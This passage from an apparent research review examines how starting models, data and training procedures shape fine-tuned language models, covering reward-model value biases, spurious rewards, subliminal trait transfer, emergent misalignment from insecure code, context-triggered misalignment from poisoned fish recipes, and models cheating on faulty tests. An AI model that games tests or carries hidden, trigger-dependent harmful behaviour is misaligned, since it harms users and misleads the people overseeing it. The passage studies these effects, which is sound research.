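The rest of the conflict is real. Two identical responses have a CHES score of exactly zero, because $S^-$ equals $S^+$. A lightly revised response will often score close to zero too, unless the revision changes the later embeddings a great deal. In a dataset where most scores are well below zero, a filter that keeps the lowest 5% would probably discard such pairs, though some of them may be the most valuable. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) finds that reward models represent the two responses in a reasoning pair as especially close together, although a small difference there can decide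 whether the answer is correct. Closeness also weakens the reward model's update from a pair, even when that pair is among the most useful for training.

Another option is to keep similar pairs and change how the model learns from them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that a pair unsuitable for a margin loss can still contain useful information. Its method tries small changes to the parameters and looks for those that make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. *ComPO* (2025) takes a similar approach and identifies difficult pairs by comparing the log-probabilities of the two responses, which is a cruder measure than CHES but easier to compute.

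Nobody appears to have computed CHES scores for minimally revised pairs, which would test both kinds of similarity together. *DCRM* comes closest, since its distance counts the reference model's log-probabilities as well as edits. But two unrelated responses can be equally probable, so log-probabilities can't replace CHES scores. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results show that the two questions are at least partly separate. The probabilities of preferred and rejected responses changed in very similar ways during training on the CLAIR and Stronger Preferred datasets, yet the trained models performed very differently. A direct test would be to divide the CLAIR pairs into those with high and low CHES scores, then train on each half with DPO and with APO-zero. If training on the high-scoring half did no harm, the warning about similar pairs would apply mainly to responses that mean the same thing.

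## What the starting model contributes

Razin and colleagues' CHES score suggests that the same preference pair can affect two models differently. To measure the starting model's contribution more generally, researchers keep the data and the objective fixed and change only the model. This comparison rarely isolates a cause, because model families differ in size, vocabulary, pretraining text and earlier fine-tuning. A different result shows that the starting model matters, but not which of these differences is responsible.

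The starting model affects the result of RLHF by serving as the reference model, and it can also affect the result through the reward model. Developers often build the reward model from the same model family, so the reward may carry over tendencies from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even a different pretraining seed changes which responses a reward model selects. A different model family changes its scores more systematically.

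### Love and freedom

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) uses exhaustive token search, which gives a reward model a prompt asking for a one-word answer, scores every token in its vocabulary as a reply, and ranks the tokens by reward. Because the method scores every token instead of sampling, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

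To measure such differences, they used a dictionary from psychology that lists agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). They tested ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models don't simply give certain words a high score whatever the question.

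The effect is medium-sized. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, was between 0.40 and 0.43, so the rankings overlap a good deal. The difference is clearer among the ten highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy is trained to maximise the reward. On average, these included 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama.

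These ten reward models came from several developers and differed in size and data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. On a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, but overcoming it took roughly 100,000 pairs, more than twice the number of prompts Pan and colleagues took from UltraFeedback. The choice of dataset made little difference.

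Even training on 100,000 preference pairs did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. One built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one, and the gap between it and the Llama model didn't shrink during training. Two reward models from another group, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training included a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

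The difference already exists before reward training. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models give to each word, and found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions. They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward. By the algebra behind DPO, one model is what reinforcement learning would produce from the other if the reward were the log-ratio of their probabilities. The raw ratio exaggerates irrelevant tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a trillion, the log-ratio is 13.8, although neither would ever write it. They therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

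$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under Gemma and Llama, respectively. Of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. Across 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" always scored higher than "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size. A larger model from the same family is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

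The reference model and the reward model can reinforce each other. As an invented example, suppose a Gemma policy gives "Love" four times the probability of "Freedom", and a Gemma reward model scores "Love" higher by 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of "Love" over "Freedom" by 7.4, to about 30 to 1. If a Llama policy and a Llama reward model favor "Freedom" by the same amounts, their odds become 1 to 30. Training therefore increases the difference between the two policies' odds from a factor of 16 to a factor of almost 900. A stronger KL penalty would reduce the effect of the reward, but it would also keep each policy closer to its own starting point.

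One-word answers are a narrow test, although the group's earlier work found similar patterns in replies of up to nine tokens. Preference datasets also probably rarely compare one-word answers. If so, the preference loss hardly constrains the difference in reward between "Love" and "Freedom", and pretraining determines it.

### When training makes reward models alike

An earlier study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put "I am a woman." before one copy of a response and "I am a man." before another, then recorded which copy a reward model preferred. They also tested statements about race and copies with no added statement. An unbiased reward model would choose each copy half the time. A Llama 2 reward model trained on answers from a legal-advice forum on Reddit preferred the "woman" copy to the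 unmarked copy in 98.8% of cases and to the "man" copy in about 90%. Adding "I am a woman." to the worse of two real answers lowered the model's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

To find the source of the bias, Kumar and colleagues asked the underlying language models, before any reward training, which of two responses was better. Each model had different preferences. Flan-T5-Large preferred "I am white" to "I am hispanic", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the reward models all leaned towards "woman" and "black". Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data.

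Both studies found that training brought reward models closer together, so they disagree only about how close. The amount of data can't explain the disagreement, because each Reddit dataset had on the order of 10,000 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 pairs that Christian and colleagues needed. A more likely explanation is what the data cover. Reddit commenters often write about themselves, and models trained on their comments preferred any statement of identity to none, while models trained on a dataset of machine-written responses preferred no statement. Both kinds of data apparently contain a cue about first-person statements that is strong enough to override the language model's earlier preference. Christian and colleagues' datasets may not contain a comparable cue about love and freedom.

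The two measures also differ. Kumar and colleagues' test mainly shows which copy wins, and a win rate close to 100% leaves little room for differences between models. Even so, on the legal-advice data, the average deviation from an even split on the gender test ranged from 36 to 48 percentage points across seven models. Christian and colleagues compared ranks, which can reveal a difference even when the same item ranks first in both models. Neither paper rules out that one reward model could show both effects, with the data determining its reaction to "I am a woman." and pretraining determining its ranking of "Freedom".

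### Rewards from a coin toss

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers allows a more extreme test, because researchers can remove all useful information from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, using GRPO with five rewards. They used the same problem collection and settings for each reward, with no KL penalty. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

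| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the starting model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model gave most often | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding Qwen's answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. On Llama and OLMo 2 models, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers mostly had little effect or made the models worse, although the OLMo 2 models still improved when training rewarded correct answers. A developer who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily attribute a gain to the reward when it came from the starting model. Shao and colleagues found that two published methods that learn from very little supervision also worked well on Qwen but often failed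 on other model families.

"Spurious Rewards: Rethinking Training Signals in RLVR" traces part of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, the model did this in 65% of solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

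Prompting results support this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each solution with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points without any training. The same statement lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned OLMo 2 model already wrote code in 98% of its solutions, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. Whether strengthening an existing habit helps or harms therefore depends on the model.

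Code is only part of the explanation. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from solutions containing Python, rewarding boxed answers no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still produced as large a gain on MATH-500 as before.

### Clipping, contamination or strength

It is still unclear why random rewards would strengthen any habit. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward, so a solution is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, and the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, the limit on step size that GRPO takes from PPO, upsets this balance. With the usual limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1.2 times its value at sampling, while a negative advantage can still lower it. A token that began at 2% reaches the upper limit at 2.4%, but one that began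 at 85% would reach it only at 102%, so the limit never applies. Clipping would therefore favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the reliable gain disappeared, although some runs still improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of a February 2026 revision.

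Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the opposite. In their runs with the same model, switching clipping off often improved the score, and switching it on could lower it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the runs because, under random rewards, the unclipped part changes direction at each step and tends to cancel out, whereas a small bias from clipping can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Both groups report large differences between runs without clipping, so chance may account for some of their disagreement.

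Contamination is the second explanation. If the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data, random rewards might only make the model better at recalling them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and it answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly without seeing the full question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly.

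Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen on these problems, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

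But the new problems, unlike those in MATH-500, are long chains of arithmetic whose answers run to many decimal places, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with them. Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen model scored much lower when its prompt used the official chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it back to its score without the format.

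Chen and colleagues propose a third explanation, the strength of the model. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ solutions to a problem are right. They define the damage from random rewards as the advantage that correct solutions would have received from true rewards minus what they actually receive, before dividing by the standard deviation. Its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{damage}] = \frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 solutions, the damage is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are right. Strong models should therefore lose less from random rewards and train more smoothly than models that are right half the time, but the formula alone doesn't predict an advantage over models that are rarely right. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, a smaller share of the damage comes from rewarding wrong solutions. Neither point explains why a model would improve, because the average damage equals the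 entire advantage that true rewards would have given. Random rewards therefore give correct solutions no net push on average, however strong the model is.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the formula. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, so random rewards can help a model outside the Qwen family. But Chen and colleagues note that both the Llama model's base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so the improvement could still come from recall. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain, which suggests that contamination doesn't guarantee one.

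*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It is easier to explain why Qwen's score on an old benchmark rises than to show that Qwen has become better at mathematics.

### Identical responses, different models

A weakness of these experiments is that ordinary reinforcement learning trains each model on its own responses, so changing the starting model also changes the training data. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed the difference in data. They used two checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. One came from the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens. The other came from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected, task-focused text. The second checkpoint had trained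 on only about 0.13% more text than the first.

Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint generate a set of responses to arithmetic problems, and they assigned rewards to the responses by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets. For each set, the two checkpoints received the same responses and rewards, and the small adapter layers being trained started with the same weights. They ran each combination of checkpoint and set 16 times, with 500 updates per run. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

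| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Mean gain (points) | Mean gain without the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 | 11.7 |

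The mid-training checkpoint gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for this, because the same wrong answers happened to earn rewards in both cases. Some property of the checkpoint must affect how it responds to the same updates. Recall of particular answers is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the problems were newly generated.

Results varied between runs, which limits how much can be concluded from the averages. With the pretraining checkpoint's responses, nearly all of the mid-training checkpoint's advantage came from a single run that reached 80%. The advantage is much more convincing with the other set of responses, where it remains after the best run is removed.

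Measuring gains in percentage points also affects the comparison, since the checkpoints began at different accuracies. On the mid-training checkpoint's responses, average accuracy roughly doubled for both checkpoints, from 2.5% to 5.4% for one and from 13.5% to 27.2% for the other. The experiment therefore separates the effect of the checkpoint from the effect of its responses, but it doesn't separate the checkpoint's capacity to learn from its starting accuracy. In the same paper, two OLMo checkpoints that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when training rewarded correct answers, so starting accuracy alone did not predict what training could achieve.

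Mao and colleagues also followed OLMo 2 through its development, this time letting each checkpoint train on its own responses. Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Mid-training made large gains from random rewards possible but not reliable. At the first mid-training checkpoint, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, but most of that came from four of the eight runs. This was the largest average gain among the twelve mid-training checkpoints they tested. Only three checkpoints had average gains above 10 points, and the worst had an average loss of 11.8.

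Mao and colleagues also replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, a later mid-training checkpoint improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction contains no mathematics, so it probably prompts a way of answering that the model already has, which some runs then strengthen by chance. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial. For example, the model may have become more reliable at producing answers it could already give.

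### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The starting model can also determine what a model learns from its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the sequences, which had no apparent connection to owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

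The effect mostly disappeared when the model that wrote the numbers (the teacher) and the model trained on them (the student) came from different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which apparently began from the same initial parameters. Harmful traits can also pass from teacher to student through numbers. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow, flawed task. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with emergent misalignment gave some harmful answers when they shared the teacher's base model.

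A simplified version of their proof shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have the original parameters, and let the teacher's differ from them by a small change $\Delta$. If $J$ is the matrix that shows how the outputs change with the parameters, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is

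$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta J^\top J \Delta \rangle = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, $J\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between their outputs, and the argument fails. The proof covers one small step, so it doesn't show how strong the effect will be after long training.

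This matters for preference data because language models now write much of it. A developer could read every number in Cloud and colleagues' dataset without finding the trait, and could train a model from another family on it without seeing any effect.

### Choosing the starting point

If pretraining settles much of what later training data leave open, developers could try to shape pretraining deliberately. Christian and colleagues review several attempts. Some groups removed harmful material from the pretraining text, which made the models harder to misuse. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining and got better results than by adding them afterwards.

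*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how a model behaves. The study pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of synthetic text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. The differences shrank after the usual later training but did not disappear, much like the gap between Christian and colleagues' reward models. The models were small by current standards, and a model's choices in written scenarios may not match what it does when it acts on its own.

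A developer could also add a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on documents that describe its intended behaviour and the reasons for it. In the example of pupils whose teachers are always wrong, the documents could explain that the model should correct false statements and confirm true ones. The preference pairs would still fit both "prefer the true reply" and "contradict the teacher", but the starting model would already lean towards the first. To check whether this works, the developer would have to test the model on cases where the teacher is right.

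## What the training procedure contributes

The exact solution of the RLHF objective depends only on the reward, the reference model and $\beta$, so every run that reached it with the same three would end with the same model. Real runs usually stop before that point, and a loss such as DPO's allows many solutions. Two runs with the same starting model, data and objective can therefore produce different models. The difference can come from where the responses are sampled, the learning rate, the length of training, the order of the data, or the instructions attached to the examples.

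### Fixed responses and fresh ones

Researchers call ordinary DPO offline, because its dataset is fixed, and PPO and GRPO online, because they keep sampling new responses. Even if the responses in DPO's dataset were sampled from the starting model, they are on-policy only at the first step, because training then changes the model.

The "both down" model from the comparison of losses almost never gives the pupil answer A or answer B, but offline DPO would go on comparing A with B. Online training acts on whatever replies the model drifts towards. If an online algorithm sampled eight replies from this model, nearly all of them would be something other than A or B, and the algorithm would raise or lower the probability of each according to its reward.

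The mathematical name for the offline problem is coverage. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that supplied the responses in the dataset, $\pi$ the trained policy, and $e(y)$ the error in the learned reward for response $y$. Training on the dataset keeps the average squared error small under $\mu$, but what matters is the error under $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[e^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,e^2\right] \le \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[e^2\right]$$

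Suppose that lists of facts make up 0.1% of the dataset and 50% of what the trained policy writes. The ratio is then 500, so if the average squared error is 0.01 on the dataset, it could be as high as 5 on the policy's text. That corresponds to an error of about 3 in the reward for lists, which is enough for a bad reply to score much higher than a good one. If the dataset contains no lists, the ratio is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error.

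Online training does not remove this problem, because the reward model learned from a fixed set of pairs. But it measures the KL penalty on text the policy currently writes, so the penalty rises as the policy drifts away from the dataset. Online training has its own coverage gap, because it can't reinforce a response the model never samples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight samples contains it less than 1% of the time, but a preference pair can supply it directly.

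The early comparisons of DPO with PPO usually changed both the algorithm and the source of the responses, so they can't show whether fresh responses are better. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 that varied only the source give no general ranking of sources. *More is Less* got the safest models by training them on responses they had written themselves, whereas Cai and colleagues got models that were better at programming by taking the rejected solutions from a smaller model. These results revise the advice on where responses should come from, but they don't settle whether online algorithms are better.

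### Insecure code and thirteen models

Emergent misalignment shows how the learning rate and the length of training can affect what a model learns. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The training data fitted both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "do harm", so they did not determine which the model would learn.

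Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using two seeds for the open models. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times, and a Claude model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. For a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about hunting the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code, and about ending the friendship when trained on secure code.

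Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so the researchers subtracted the insecure copy's score from the secure copy's. They counted a model as misaligned if the difference was statistically significant. GPT-4o was misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned on both seeds. Three more were misaligned on one seed. One of the other seven had alignment scores for only one seed.

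The effect grew with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. A few very large models account for most of the correlation, and the study had to estimate the size of GPT-4o. Size can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and DeepSeek-V3.1 have the same number of parameters but average differences of 1.8 and 3.7 points, respectively.

To find out when the misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints from the open models' 40 training steps. The table shows the seven runs that ended misaligned. The "last safe step" is the latest checkpoint without a significant difference between the two copies, and the last column shows how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned by then.

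| Model | Seed | Final difference | Last safe step | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 3.06 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 4.42 | 8 | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 2.29 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 1.02 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 1.21 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 1.00 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 2.06 | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining and that developers can avoid it by stopping training early.

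Calling these checkpoints "safe" overstates the result, because it means only that the test found no significant difference. On seed 100, Llama-3.1-70B finished with a difference of 0.99 (p = 0.051) and counted as aligned, while Qwen3-235B finished with a difference of 1.02 and counted as misaligned.

OpenAI does not give outside developers the intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the difference in alignment fell 76.5%, from 2.38 to 0.56 points. They tried only one reduced rate, so another might do better.

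A lower learning rate and a shorter run both leave the model closer to its starting point, because each step moves the parameters by roughly the learning rate times the gradient. The behaviour with the strongest gradient changes first, which in these runs was usually performance on the coding task. A lower learning rate could also lead to a different solution that fits the data equally well without the broad harm.

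### Overtraining or ordinary training

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

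Some runs seemed up to 17 points better on a 100-point scale when tested on only 24 questions, but with 200 or more questions the largest advantage was between 1.5 and 4.1 points. No schedule therefore produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same or a lower loss. On a set of 320 questions about harmful topics, the correlation between training loss and alignment was 0.84. The schedules mainly affected how well the model learned the data, and its alignment depended on that.

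In most of their other combinations of model and dataset, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the fall in the logarithm of the loss. This may explain why misalignment seems to appear late. If every halving of the loss lowers alignment by five points, a fall from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers it as much as a fall from 0.8 to 0.4. But the later fall might barely change the model's score on a test of the task, because the model already passes it.

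On this reading, nothing special happens when the task is complete. Stopping early works because it accepts a slightly higher loss, and "overtrained" only means that the developer didn't need the last reduction in loss. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for DeepSeek-V3.1 fit their own account better, since the model's alignment hardly changed for eight steps and then dropped sharply. Zhang and colleagues tested their schedules on one model and one dataset, so they can't rule out that larger models behave differently. They also had no equivalent of the secure-code copies. In another of their experiments, even the most upvoted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, so part of what they measured may be damage that fine-tuning causes in general.

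The overtraining account fits the medical data worst. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned. One had no safe checkpoint. At their last safe checkpoint, the other 11 had completed an average of only 38.6% of their total fall in training loss, and none had reached 90%. The 38.6% average isn't directly comparable with the 93% for code, which comes from a test of the task and not from the loss. Even so, a model can't learn to give dangerous advice and still score well on questions about safety and harm. Early stopping helps when the task is distinct from the harm the developer wants to avoid.

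Early stopping also failed in two of 13 insecure-code runs in which the model became less truthful. By the last safe checkpoint, Llama-3.1-70B had learned none of the task and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned 5.9%. With the other seed, the models had learned 93% and 100% by their last safe checkpoints. The seed alone can therefore determine whether a good stopping point exists.

A model may score well at a checkpoint even if it has become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models with system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation), such as one telling the model to be evil. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code copy's 36% than to the fully trained copy's 74%. Under several such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did so 43% to 48% of the time, compared with about 52% for the fully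 trained copy and at most 27% for the secure-code copy. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in DeepSeek but mainly hidden it in Qwen.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) found that the effectiveness of a different defence, which penalises changes in selected internal features of the model, also depended on the length of training. The defence worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued.

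### The order of good and bad data

The order of the examples matters because each update starts from the parameters that the previous one left behind. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the loss on two examples, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ the matrices of second derivatives. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, training on example 1 and then example 2, rather than the reverse, changes the final parameters by about

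$$\eta^2\left(H_2\,g_1 - H_1\,g_2\right)$$

For a single pair of updates, a learning rate ten times smaller makes the effect of their order a hundred times smaller. These effects can still add up over a long run, especially when all the data of one kind come before all the data of another. Xu and colleagues attributed the widely different DPO margins in their runs to data order.

Training order could be a tool for alignment if good examples at the end undid the effect of bad ones. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or with the conversations last. With mixed data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answers as Python strings,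 the rate rose to 22% for a model trained on 20% insecure code. They call this conditional misalignment because the harmful behaviour appears only when the prompt resembles the training data.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers only 0.4% of the time, still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Putting the good data last looks far more effective than mixing it with the bad data, but this comparison isn't a controlled test of order because the amounts of good and bad data also differed.

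Another of their datasets shows how a mixture of harmful and harmless examples can teach a model to do harm only in some contexts. It contained recipes in which every fish dish had a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A model can fit these data by learning to do harm when the subject is fish. After training on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The harm extended beyond recipes, and a developer who didn't know that the poisoned recipes were all for fish would have had little reason to test for it.

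### An instruction that changes the lesson

Developers can also change what a model learns without changing the responses in its training data. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with mathematics problems whose answers were written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals.

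The likely mechanism follows from the supervised loss, which pushes up the score of the next training token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a Spanish word has a probability of 2% without the instruction and 95% with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.98 to 0.05, so training does little to make the model use Spanish more in general. The instruction doesn't make capital letters more probable, so the push towards them remains.

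Two further experiments support this explanation. For insecure code, an instruction that described the flaw reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similar one that only mentioned writing code did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the instruction "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish. A matching instruction for Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect, so the method isn't fully predictable. In both experiments, the instruction's effect depends on what the starting model already associates with it.

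The same approach also reduces emergent misalignment. When every training example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate of misaligned answers for GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20% to 3%.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of inoculation because the model generates its own training data. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in such training, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar benefit when they trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned unless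 their prompts described cheating as acceptable. With such prompts, they were about as well aligned as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

Jose and Stastny also tried delivering the same message before reinforcement learning began. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had seen neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. Documents did work when they created a new association, between cheating and particular ethical views, but not when they had to overturn the existing one between cheating and bad character. This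 suggests that explaining a model's intended behaviour in advance may not settle how it later generalises.

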